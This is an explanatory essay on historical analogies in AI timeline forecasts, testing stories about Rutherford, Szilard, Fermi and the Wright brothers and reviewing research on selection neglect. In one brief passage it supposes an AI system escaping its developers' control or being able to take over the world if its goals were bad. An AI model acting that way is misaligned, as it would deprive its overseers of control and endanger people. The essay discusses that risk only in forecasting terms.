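# Arguing from the fastest breakthroughs: historical analogies in AI timeline forecasts

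## What is the argument from fast breakthroughs?

Technology forecasters often reason from history, and a few examples recur in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). The Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane in 1903, and the physicist Enrico Fermi ran the first nuclear reactor in 1942. As the stories are usually told, a leading figure in each field had thought the achievement remote or impossible only a few years earlier. People who make the fast-case argument infer from such stories that because some past breakthroughs came very quickly, the one they are forecasting will too. In AI, that breakthrough is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work.

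The philosopher Toby Ord gave a careful version of the argument in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. In a passage that Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) quotes at length, Ord asks readers to remember "how quickly new technologies can be upon us". He says that when eminent scientists call a technology impossible or distant, we have reason to doubt the technology but should not bet our lives that they are right. Besides Fermi and the Wrights, he cites Ernest Rutherford, the leading atomic physicist of 1933, who dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy shortly before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

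Ord was following an earlier essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky was responding to people who thought it was too soon to work on making AGI safe. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but makes it socially acceptable to leave the building. He expected AGI to arrive without any such signal because important technologies very often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", and he gave flight and nuclear energy as examples.

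Set out as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Powered flight and nuclear energy arrived within a few years of leading experts calling them impossible or far off.
2. AGI is like them in whatever made their arrival so sudden.
3. So AGI may arrive soon, even though experts call it far off.

People interpret the word "may" in this argument differently. Some read the stories as proof that a fast breakthrough is possible, others as showing that experts' denials are weak evidence, and others conclude that this breakthrough will probably be fast. The same few stories do not support these three claims equally well.

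### Three conclusions from the same stories

One sound case is enough to show that a fast breakthrough is possible. If an inventor once predicted that a machine was fifty years away and flew it two years later, then breakthroughs can come much sooner than their inventors expect, and anyone who had ruled that out was wrong. The possibility alone can also be enough reason for a cautious person to act. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay that the research organisation Forethought published in March 2026, Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor cannot carry on as normal just because the experts also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet.

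The claim that experts' denials are weak evidence needs more support, because it concerns how often confident experts are wrong. Aird, who largely agrees with Ord and Yudkowsky about AI, thinks the stories carry less weight than those two suggest. Four failed forecasts show that experts can be wrong when they call something impossible, but not whether this happens one time in a hundred or most of the time, because someone looking for such mistakes could find four either way.

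Yudkowsky makes a better argument than the list of blunders, though, by explaining why forecasters make them. He holds that "fifty years" usually means something like "I don't see how to do this", and that this feels the same whether the breakthrough is five decades or two years away. Progress depends on the people who know most, and nearly everyone who comments on it knows less than they do. Researchers also judge difficulty by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb in 2017 was that one graduate student could do in a week whatever the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

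Some of the support for the argument came from AI itself. Yudkowsky describes asking a conference panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a score of 80% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. The best results then were 50 to 60%, and within months somebody had reached about 70%, so the forecast had not failed. The panel's silence is stronger evidence for the argument than that result. Yudkowsky also cites a survey that asked some AI researchers when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could fully automate every *occupation*. The first group gave even odds of this happening within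 44 years, and the second within 121 years. Researchers with a worked-out model of the future should not give answers 77 years apart to questions so close in meaning.

Some denials are still worth something. An engineer who says that a power station will not open next year, because the builders need six years to pour the concrete and install the turbines, is not just baffled but knows what work remains. Yudkowsky replies that nobody understands AGI well enough to make that kind of denial, because knowing that it is decades away would require knowing which pieces are missing and how hard they are to get. The disagreement depends mainly on whether he is right about this, and stories about aeroplanes cannot settle it.

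Of the conclusions drawn from fast breakthroughs, the one that AGI will probably come fast requires the most evidence, yet these examples support it least. Supporting it requires some idea of what share of comparable technologies arrived quickly, which a list of technologies chosen for their speed cannot provide.

Ord and Yudkowsky mostly do not argue for it. In his essay, Yudkowsky explicitly warns that "fifty years" is no sign of imminent success, and points out that people were also putting AGI fifty years off sixty years earlier. In online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe that when Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have added that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. They think it is easy to predict that a technology will arrive but hard to predict when. Ord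 does give dates, but very loose ones. His median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, and he puts the chance of its coming within five years at about one in five. In a later interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord lists forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will" as a mistake.

Stories of fast breakthroughs can justify some change in a forecast. Suppose someone expects AGI in 2080 only because a famous scientist said so. If the stories persuade this person that such pronouncements carry little information, they no longer have a reason to favor 2080. They should move some probability to earlier years and some to later ones, which leaves a wide spread of dates. Concluding that AGI will probably come soon takes a further reason that doesn't depend on examples like the Wright brothers, such as a measured trend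 in what AI systems can do.

### What "fast" measures

A technology can move quickly through one stage of its development and slowly through another. The stages run from an idea to its first working demonstration, from demonstration to a useful product, and from that product to widespread use. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, traced thirteen technologies through the later stages. Solar power's stages were decades apart. Scientists established in the late 1870s that light can generate electricity in selenium, Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and commercial solar plants first fed the electricity grid 37 years after that. The video cassette recorder, which dates from 1956, was also slow to reach the shops, but once on sale in Britain it took only eight years to become widespread,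 which the team defined as reaching a fifth of its eventual peak in use.

The famous stories often leave it unclear which of these stages was fast. Wilbur Wright's two years run from a moment of doubt in 1901 to a flight in 1903, but people had been trying to fly for much longer. Nuclear energy took nine years to get from Szilard's idea to Fermi's reactor, and the more startling figure of three or four years starts from Fermi's scepticism in 1939. A short gap between a bad forecast and the event reflects the forecaster's error at least as much as the speed of the technology. ChatGPT's rush of early users, another favourite example, shows how quickly people took up a finished product, not how long the underlying research took.

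These distinctions matter because forecasters do not all predict the same event. An AI timeline is a forecast of how long AI will take to reach some threshold of power or influence. Ord counts the years until AI has transformative effects on the world. In *AI Timelines* (2023), a published discussion, three forecasters instead consider how many years will pass before somebody builds transformative AI. Each had spent hundreds of hours on the question, and their median estimates of the time until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely were 4, 13 and 40 years.

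A forecast of when somebody will build such a system should look at the time from idea to demonstration, and flight and fission are at least relevant to that. Forecasting when AI will change the economy also requires considering how products spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus mostly on this spread in their 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay comparing AI to electricity and other general-purpose technologies. They hold that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, so its effects will be gradual even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly. A review of their work on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new writing, gives an example in which one company produces a better language model, another builds a legal research tool on it, and somebody then has to persuade law firms to adopt the tool.

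Ord expects this kind of lag even for a system far more intelligent than any person. Such a system would resemble an exceptionally bright graduate who had never run a company or lived through a recession. Ord thinks it could need six months to twenty years to become competent at a senior job, depending on the job, though many copies might shorten that time by pooling what they learn.

Slow adoption gives people more time to prepare for unemployment, but it helps much less with the risk that an AI system might escape its developers' control, since a dangerous system would not need customers. Ord's threshold for transformative AI includes the power to take over the world if the system's goals were bad, which depends more on what somebody has built than on what businesses have bought. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, where better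 design cannot remove them.

### Counting cases

To argue that a breakthrough will probably be fast, a forecaster has to count how many comparable breakthroughs were fast and how many were not. The past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable are called a reference class. A couple wondering how long their new kitchen will take might use their neighbours' kitchens as a reference class. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened across the whole class. If a commuter's train has been late on six of the last thirty mornings, the base rate of lateness is 20%, even if the commuter remembers the late mornings best.

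An outside view is a forecast based on the record of similar cases, whereas an inside view is based on the details of the case itself. For example, according to University College Cork's *How long does energy innovation take*, some of its energy engineering students guessed that a new technology of their own would need eight to ten years to reach full commercial use. They were presumably thinking about their own idea and how good it was. The thirteen technologies that Gross and colleagues studied took a median of 32 years to get from the first laboratory test to widespread use.

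Forecasters use "outside view" loosely, which has caused trouble in arguments about AI. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three forecasters in the 2023 discussion, traces the phrase to forecasting from a reference class and complains that people now apply it to deference, gut feeling and the suspicion that something sounds like science fiction. He also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which can rest on fewer cases and a weaker resemblance, and credits Yudkowsky with pointing out that people often present one as the other. By that standard, flight and fission are analogies. They can suggest what to look out for, but forecasters cannot derive a frequency from them.

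Even a long list of cases misleads if it suffers from survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that succeeded or that people remember. For example, old houses can make past builders seem better than they were, because the bad houses have fallen down. Gross and colleagues chose only technologies that had succeeded, partly because good data existed for them, so their figure of 32 years applies only to successes. The famous stories are even more selective, because people collect the claims of impossibility that proved wrong and ignore the correct ones, such as the many scientists' statements that perpetual motion is impossible.

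The same kind of argument can be made from slow technologies. Fusion power is the standard example. Enthusiasts have expected it within a few decades since the 1950s, so, the argument goes, we should expect AGI to keep being delayed too. When the forum MetaFilter discussed Yudkowsky's essay in October 2017, one member replied almost at once that AI had been ten years away for longer than they had been alive. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, lists a "Nothing Ever Happens" heuristic among his reasons for allowing some chance of dates after 2045, though he admits to applying it naively.

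Slow cases have the same limits as fast ones. Fusion shows that a technology can disappoint its admirers for generations, which gives some reason to discount enthusiasts' promises, but it does not show that AGI will probably be late. Wrongly expecting AGI soon does usually cause less harm than wrongly expecting it late, just as a town that prepares for an eruption that never comes usually loses less than a town caught unprepared. But the chance of a long wait is also worth planning for. Ord argues that a five-year project might lose between a fifth and a half of its expected value because AI could arrive first, and would still be the better choice if it promised ten times the impact of something quicker.

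## Are the famous stories accurate?

The events in the famous stories about Rutherford, Fermi and the Wright brothers did happen. The doubtful parts are mostly the ones that make the stories startling, such as how soon the expert was proved wrong, what he meant, and whether he was making a forecast at all.

### From "moonshine" to the bomb

Rutherford spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. Two days later the Evening Star, a New Zealand newspaper, printed a short cable about the speech, *MARSH OF SCIENCE* (1933), in which he flatly called the hope of getting energy from split atoms moonshine. In fuller reports he made a narrower claim. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how physicists reacted to the discovery of fission, quotes him as ruling out atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our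 present knowledge". The London Times report, reprinted in the physics blog Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), quoted him as calling splitting atoms "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy".

Rutherford was right about the process he was discussing. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in his laboratory, had split lithium nuclei in 1932 by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (an electron volt is the energy an electron gains from one volt), but only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split. Even with protons of only 20,000 electron volts, the experimenters would have put in more than 100,000 times the energy they got out.

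The remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany for London, and he looked for a way around the problem. He found it in the neutron, which Rutherford's laboratory had identified in 1932. A nucleus repels protons because both carry a positive charge, but a neutron has no charge and can get in. If some element absorbed one neutron and gave off two, those two could trigger the same reaction in two more nuclei, then four, and so on. This nuclear chain reaction would produce its own projectiles, so the energy spent firing protons would no longer matter.

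In *The Precipice*, Ord writes that Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction "the very next morning", though he notes in a footnote that people dispute the timing. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, dates the idea to a day in September. Badash and colleagues write that before Szilard had the idea, he went to Cambridge and proposed a chain reaction using charged particles, which Rutherford knew could not work. Szilard later told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out of the office, and the historians suggest that this may have led him to think of neutrons. The patent application has a firmer date. *Anniversary*, Adams's short history for the American Nuclear Society, puts it at 12 March 1934. So Szilard took six months at most, and "the very next morning" is possible but unproven.

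The patent was a long way from a bomb, or even a reactor, because Szilard did not know which element would work. He wrongly thought beryllium might. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history of the physicists' attempts at secrecy, leading British physicists thought his scheme unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. At the end of 1938, after ruling out indium, another candidate, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, and asked to withdraw it. A month later he cabled London to disregard the letter because he had heard about fission.

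That letter should be as famous as the moonshine remark. Szilard had thought about the problem longer than anyone and badly wanted others to take it seriously, yet he was ready to give up on it in the same month that two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found what he needed. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and, to their amazement, found barium, an element whose nucleus weighs little more than half as much. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and Frisch called this fission.

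The discovery of fission could have come much sooner. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, a later and more detailed study than his book, Ord (2022) notes that Fermi's team had been splitting uranium in Rome since 1934 but thought they were making new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested the right explanation that year, but without proof, and it had little influence. After the news of fission came out in early 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a neutron chain reaction within about a week. Only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of one in the previous six years.

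Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the bomb followed in the summer of 1945, but the American effort had been slow to start. In October 1939, President Roosevelt received a letter from Albert Einstein, drafted largely by Szilard, about the possibility of a bomb, and set up a committee. Ord describes the committee as badly run and short of resources, and says it held the work back for three years. In the three years after the government committed itself, it spent more than a hundred times as much as in the three years before. Katja Grace also studied this history for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. According to MIRI's summary of her findings, *New report* (2015), Szilard made several important predictions that came true, but the committee his letter produced does not appear to have caused the later acceleration.

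### Where the clock starts

This one history can yield almost any speed a storyteller wants:

| Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Rutherford's speech, September 1933 | Szilard's idea, in the usual telling | overnight |
| Full American commitment, about 1942 | The bomb, 1945 | about 3 years |
| Fermi's "remote possibility", early 1939 | First reactor, December 1942 | nearly 4 years |
| Discovery of fission, December 1938 | The bomb, 1945 | nearly 7 years |
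| Szilard's idea, 1933 | First reactor, 1942 | 9 years |
| Szilard's idea, 1933 | The bomb, 1945 | 12 years |
| Frederick Soddy's public warning, 1903 | The bomb, 1945 | 42 years |

Soddy, a chemist who had worked with Rutherford, wrote in 1903 that the earth was a storehouse of explosives possibly awaiting a detonator. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. Nobody then had any idea how to build one, so the 42 years from Soddy's remark to the first bomb in 1945 are a fair measure of how long people can correctly expect a technology without being able to date it, but not of engineering speed. Rutherford was talking about a source of power in his 1933 speech, and a reactor first generated electricity 18 years later, in 1951.

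All these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The three-year figure covers the time a rich country at war needed to build the bomb once its scientists knew roughly how. Ord estimates that the project employed about one American in a thousand at its peak. The seven-year figure adds the years when the government paid little attention. The twelve-year figure also includes five years of waiting for a discovery that nobody could schedule, which matter most to a forecaster who thinks AGI still needs some missing insight. A forecaster who thinks the needed insights have already arrived has more reason to look at the shorter figures. Anyone who chooses the three-year figure because it is the most exciting has not argued for which of these situations we are in.

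### Did Rutherford mean it?

Aird's fact-check in *Failures in technology forecasting?* draws mostly on qualifications Ord had already made in his own footnotes. In one, Ord concedes that Rutherford's pessimism was partly self-defeating, because it provoked Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong. Aird thought this made the failed forecast less surprising, since the timing of the refutation was not just a coincidence.

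A commenter replied that Aird had this backwards. Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to spur the discovery, so the episode shows how unpredictable technology is. And if confident denials regularly provoked people to refute them, experts would be least reliable when they were most certain, which is more alarming than anything Ord or Yudkowsky claimed. Aird accepted that he might have been wrong about this, but he did not think that forecasts generally backfire.

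The commenter is right about the logic, but the provocation probably mattered less than either of them assumed. Rutherford's remark helped to produce Szilard's idea and his patent. Hahn and Strassmann, who supplied the missing discovery of fission, were chemists trying to identify puzzling radioactive products and had no interest in proving Rutherford wrong. Within days of their discovery, other physicists recognized the possibility of a chain reaction on their own. Without the moonshine speech, Szilard's early warning would probably not have come, but the bomb would probably have been built at about the same time.

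The historian John Jenkin argues in a 2011 paper, which Backreaction quotes, that Rutherford knew neutrons might unlock atomic energy and was "adopting a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible new weapon. Some evidence supports this. Around 1930 Rutherford approached Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, and suggested that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. As early as 1916 he had said in public that he hoped nobody would learn to release this energy until people had learned to live in peace.

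Other evidence makes deliberate concealment hard to believe. In a public lecture in January 1936, Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could find an efficient way to produce them in quantity, which would be an odd thing to announce if he were trying to keep people away from neutrons. He privately told an old friend not to worry about atomic disintegration, because if it were feasible it should have happened long ago on so old a planet. After Szilard's visit, he expressed his astonishment to the first person he met in the corridor, which looks like real exasperation. Badash and colleagues could not tell whether the approach to Hankey was a hunch or idle chatter. Jenkin may be right, but the safer reading is that Rutherford disliked wild speculation, correctly thought the known methods were useless, and kept an open mind about neutrons.

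Ord thinks the public could not trust what a leading authority said, whether or not Rutherford was hiding something. Aird draws a narrower lesson, which seems fair. If Rutherford was hiding something, the case is mainly a warning about experts who have a motive to play down a danger.

The story also misleads by quoting only Rutherford. When the Associated Press asked other scientists about his speech, Isidor Rabi and two chemists agreed with him, while the physicist Ernest Lawrence said that releasing the energy was just a matter of better marksmanship. Badash and colleagues found that scientists had disagreed about this for four decades. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that practical atomic energy seemed to become more remote as knowledge advanced. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky had said in 1922 that atomic energy would inevitably come, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century. The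 biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected it too, but only after people had travelled to the moon.

So expert opinion in the 1930s can fairly be called divided. Few of the optimists deserve much credit, though, because they generally expected someone to improve the known methods, and hardly anyone foresaw that a nucleus could break into two large pieces. Landau came closest when he said in 1934 that everything would follow if somebody found a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons. This history only weakly supports the idea that experts confidently deny things that are about to happen, and is much better support for Yudkowsky's view that people in a field often cannot tell how far away a breakthrough is.

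### Fermi's ten percent

In New York in early 1939, Szilard asked Fermi to help keep fission research secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility. Rabi pressed him for a number, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

Yudkowsky and Soares retell this on the website for their book, in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*. They go straight from Szilard's idea in 1933 to his approach to Rabi and Fermi, which came more than five years later, after the discovery of fission. A reader could easily think that Fermi was rejecting the original idea. The retelling also has Fermi saying "Nuts!" to the chain reaction itself, whereas in Weart's account he says it to Szilard's plea for secrecy, which most physicists of the time would have found outrageous.

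The retelling also implies that Fermi had no physical argument for thinking the chain reaction so unlikely, and that it just felt crazy to him. Fermi saw the possibility quickly, and by one account even estimated the size of the hole that a kilogram of uranium would make in Manhattan. But according to Weart, he doubted that a splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to keep the reaction going, and nobody had yet counted them. By mid-March he and Szilard, working with colleagues at Columbia University, had estimated about two per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Even then a chain reaction looked only barely possible, because some neutrons would escape and others would be absorbed without splitting anything.

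Fermi's ten percent was therefore his estimate of the chance that a chain reaction was physically possible at all, not a forecast that a reactor was decades away. He began to change his mind within weeks, once he had a measurement. Ord's comparison of Fermi's "remote possibility" with the reactor of 1942 makes the estimate look like a mistake about timing.

Aird's main point was that Fermi's 10% estimate may not have been a mistake. An expert who gives ten possibilities a 10% chance each should expect one of them to happen. To find out whether Fermi was badly calibrated, we would need his other forecasts too, including those for remote possibilities that never happened, which people don't tell stories about.

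One commenter agreed that learning of the ten percent changed how he saw the incident. Another answered that it made little practical difference, because listeners cannot tell whether an expert's "remote" means 10% or one in a million, and they will still be surprised if experts habitually talk this way. He also thought the exact number was a distraction, because Fermi had thought a chain reaction was probably impossible only four years before he ran a reactor. The best person in the field therefore lacked most of the information needed to settle the question, which would be equally true if Fermi had said 0.001%.

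Rabi solved the first problem by asking for a number, as Aird pointed out, and AI researchers can be asked for numbers too. The commenter's other point is the strongest in the exchange, and later history supports it. In April 1939 Bohr argued that nobody could separate enough uranium-235, the rare form that fissions easily, because it "would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb". He was roughly right about the scale of the job but wrong that nobody could do it, since a country made the effort. In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb needed a few kilograms of uranium-235, where physicists had been assuming tons. Twice in about a year, a fairly small piece of work changed what the leading experts thought possible, and none of them could have said beforehand whether it would make a bomb seem more or less feasible.

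A related claim is that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Yudkowsky uses it to argue that outsiders may see little sign of AGI before it exists. Aird objected that the bomb, unlike most technology, was a secret wartime project, and that the British, German and Soviet governments had programmes of their own. He did not know of clear evidence about what the public expected, but Badash and colleagues provide plenty. Newspapers were writing about uranium bombs within weeks of the discovery of fission, and in May 1939 a New York Times reporter wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 could blow a hole a hundred miles wide. Badash and colleagues conclude that in 1939 anyone who could read, physicist or not, could have learned that such a bomb might be possible.

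The timing of the atomic bomb surprised people. Physicists in 1939 mostly thought that if anyone built one, it would be the next generation, and secrecy later hid the progress that would have corrected them. The nuclear case shows that a well-informed public can be wrong about timing by decades, but not that a technology can arrive with no public hint that it is possible.

### Flight

The most quoted bad forecast about flight is an editorial that The New York Times published on 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's piloted flying machine fell into the Potomac River on launch. Its writer guessed that mathematicians and mechanics might need between one and ten million years to produce a machine that would really fly. The Wright brothers flew one 69 days later, on 17 December. The quotation is genuine, but the writer was not an authority on flight, so the story doesn't help us judge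 how much to trust experts.

Ord says the list of eminent scientists who thought flight impossible or decades away is "staggering", but gives no examples. Yudkowsky refers to an unsourced list of such quotations. Aird searched for the first and last items on it and found good support for the first, but found the last only on pages that repeated it for inspiration. Two checks are too few to show how much of the list is real, but they are a reason to look up any quotation from it before repeating it.

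The Wilbur Wright story is better, because nobody was closer to the problem. Ord writes that two years before Wilbur achieved flight, he predicted that it was at least fifty years away. The evidence is a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, in which Wilbur confessed to having told Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". The story does not rest on a public forecast from 1901. Aird suggests that Wilbur may have invented the remark to make the achievement more impressive, that his memory may have improved it over the seven years, or that he did say it but only to vent his frustration. A commenter correctly objected that these were speculations and that Aird had found nothing wrong with the story.

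Frustration is the most likely explanation. The brothers' 1901 glider had produced far less lift than the published tables led them to expect. That autumn they tested wing shapes in a small wind tunnel they had built, and by 1902 they had a much better glider. If Wilbur said "fifty years" between the two gliders, he probably meant that he could not see what to do next, which is what Yudkowsky thinks people usually mean by such figures. The anecdote therefore supports his explanation of bad forecasts fairly well. It is a much weaker example of an expert misleading the public, because Wilbur said it once, to his brother.

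The two years in the story came at the end of a long effort. In 1799, 104 years before the Wrights' first powered flight, the English baronet George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion. Otto Lilienthal made about two thousand glides in Germany before a crash killed him in 1896, and the Wrights began from his data.

Regular passenger service took longer to arrive. The first scheduled airline to use aeroplanes opened on 1 January 1914, carried one passenger at a time across Tampa Bay in Florida, and closed after about four months. Daily flights between London and Paris began in 1919. A sceptic who said in 1901 that aeroplanes would be no use to ordinary travellers for another fifteen years or so would have been about right.

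## Why does one fast example persuade so well?

The famous stories probably persuade because listeners treat a story that somebody picked for its speed as a typical example of how breakthroughs happen. Researchers call this mistake selection neglect and have studied it with advertisements for investment funds, lists of company founders and number games. False facts do not explain the appeal, because most of the famous stories describe real events that surprised people.

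### One welfare recipient, five founders

In 1980 the psychologists Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett gave people a vivid story about one person who abused the welfare system. According to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, a textbook summary of the study, the story made people's attitudes to welfare less positive, whether the researchers had described the person as typical or atypical of welfare recipients. The label should have mattered a great deal, because a typical case would mean that abuse is common, while people can learn very little from an atypical one about anyone else on welfare.

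Attitudes are a blunt measure, though, because someone could reasonably think less of a system that lets even one person cheat it, without concluding that cheating is common. A later experiment avoided this problem by asking people to bet. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) asked people recruited online whether a founder who had graduated from college or one who had dropped out was more likely to build a "unicorn", a start-up valued at over a billion dollars.

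Some participants first saw a list of five unicorns, each with a founder who had graduated. Others saw the same five companies, each with a co-founder who had dropped out, and a third group saw no examples. Spotify could go on either list because Martin Lorentzon finished college and Daniel Ek did not. The text above each list said that there were plenty of unicorns with the other kind of founder. The researchers analysed only the bets of the 1,317 people who passed a set of checks. For people who saw a list, these included confirming that they knew it was one-sided.

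Of the people who had seen graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 47% of those who had seen no examples and 32% of those who had seen dropouts. The graduate and dropout groups differed by 55 percentage points, even though both had read true facts about the same five companies and agreed that those facts were hand-picked.

Each bet was worth only a fifth of a cent on average, because the prize was one dollar and the researchers set the chance of winning it at 1 in 500. Participants also had to choose one founder or the other, and some with no real opinion may have let the list break the tie. But at least three-quarters of the people who saw either list said they were fairly confident or better. So did 74% of the people who saw no list, which suggests that the examples mainly changed what people were confident about.

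Many participants also came up with their own reasons. Some wrote that graduating takes persistence, and others that dropouts are more creative. Among those who gave a reason, 85% of the people who had seen graduates argued for graduates, compared with 38% of the people who had seen dropouts. Something similar probably happens with the atomic bomb. Once people think of it as a model for AGI, they can easily find similarities, such as the huge budgets and the rivalry between governments.

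### What the listener does not see

Investment companies run many funds and tend to advertise the ones that have done well. Koehler and Mercer (*Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, 2009) found that the median advertised fund ranked at the 79th percentile or higher for performance. They also showed advertisements to novice investors and financial professionals. Both groups responded as if nobody had selected the results, unless the advertisement made the selection plain. The professionals' mistake is more worrying here, because we might expect people who know a field to discount its success stories.

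Koehler and Mercer think people understand selection well enough but forget to consider the larger set that the examples came from. An experiment at the University of Bonn, reported in Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), supports them. A computer drew six numbers, each 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and Enke paid participants to estimate the average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the other numbers on the side they had guessed and held back most or all of the rest. Participants had to pass a quiz on this rule before they could start.

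In one round, a participant who followed the first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average, and the best estimate was 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The 74 people who played this version answered 119 on average. Another 38 people saw the same four numbers with two 70s added, which gave them the same information, and their average answer was almost exactly 110.

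Across all eight rounds, the answers of people with missing numbers fell about halfway between the correct answer and the one that ignores what is missing. But few individuals consistently answered this way. About half the people gave answers steady enough to classify, and 87% of these either got the answer right or ignored the missing numbers completely. Apparently, people either thought of the hidden numbers or didn't. Arithmetic was not the obstacle, since almost 80% of participants gave the right answer when Enke asked them directly for the average of numbers above 100, or below it.

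Enke also ran a version in which the computer chose at random which numbers to show, so the sample was small but not slanted. People ignored the hidden numbers just as much. Even a short list of technologies chosen without bias could therefore mislead, if it leads listeners to ignore what else they know about how long inventions take.

People may overlook missing examples more or less often in real arguments about technology than in Enke's game. Enke's participants knew how many numbers were missing and why, while someone who hears about Szilard does not know how many other physicists had promising ideas in 1933, or how the storyteller came to choose him. On the other hand, participants spent less than a minute on each round, and a person who has thought about AI for a year has had much longer to notice what a story leaves out. But within the game, people who first played six rounds and learned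 the true average after every two did no better afterwards.

Selection neglect also occurs when people learn from one another. In an experiment in *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), players decided whether to invest after seeing how other people's investments had turned out. They neglected selection, and the bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. This is probably because skilled investors turn down more bad projects, so the results others see make projects in general look better. Well-read authors may have the same effect on their readers, because they know more history and can choose more striking cases from it.

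### From a vivid case to a forecast

When asked how long breakthroughs take, people start with the ones they can remember. The availability heuristic is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the examples that come most easily are often atypical. *The least likely of times* (2005) asked some people to recall any instance of an event and others to recall an atypical one. The two groups recalled equally atypical instances, but only the people free to choose any instance went on to make extreme forecasts of how they would feel about future events. The others knew that their memory was unusual and allowed for it.

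Flight and the atomic bomb are easy to remember partly because they were so extreme. Listeners can allow for this if they realize the examples are unusual, but nothing in the stories reminds them. The account of Wilbur Wright's two years goes from failure to despair to success without mentioning the inventions that took longer. *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* argues more generally that people lack the ability to understand and control for how samples reach them, whether from the world or from their own memories.

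People rarely think of the slow cases, because slow progress produces few events. Enke points out that newspapers do not run headlines saying there was no terror attack today. Similarly, no newspaper in 1936 reported that physicists had gone another year without discovering fission, though Fermi's team had unknowingly split uranium in 1934. Szilard's attempt to give up his patent is one of the few events that marked the delay.

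Fusion power is famous for being late, just as the bomb is famous for being quick, so it is not an exception. A technology that took an unremarkable thirty years, or that its inventors quietly dropped, makes a poor anecdote for either side. Someone who hears only about fusion is in the same position as the participants who saw only dropouts.

### Which warnings help

Some warnings reduced selection neglect in these experiments, while others did almost nothing. Enke added one line to the screen telling participants to think about the numbers they had not seen. On a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 means ignoring the missing numbers entirely, the average fell from 0.50 to 0.30. Koehler and Mercer used a simple cue about the wider set of funds, which eliminated the neglect when the company was large and well known. But participants in the founder experiment confirmed that their examples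 were one-sided and followed them anyway. Calling the welfare recipient atypical also made no difference.

This may be because people need something to put in place of the story. In Enke's game, anyone who remembers that numbers are missing can roughly work them out. Lifchits and colleagues told participants that there were plenty of founders of the other kind but not how many, so the five examples were still the only evidence shown. These experiments did not directly compare the two kinds of warning, so this is a guess. If it is right, adding "of course, some technologies took decades" to a fast-case argument will have little effect, and Ord's careful footnotes about Rutherford probably influence readers less than the story they qualify. A figure such as the 32-year median for energy technologies should have more effect.

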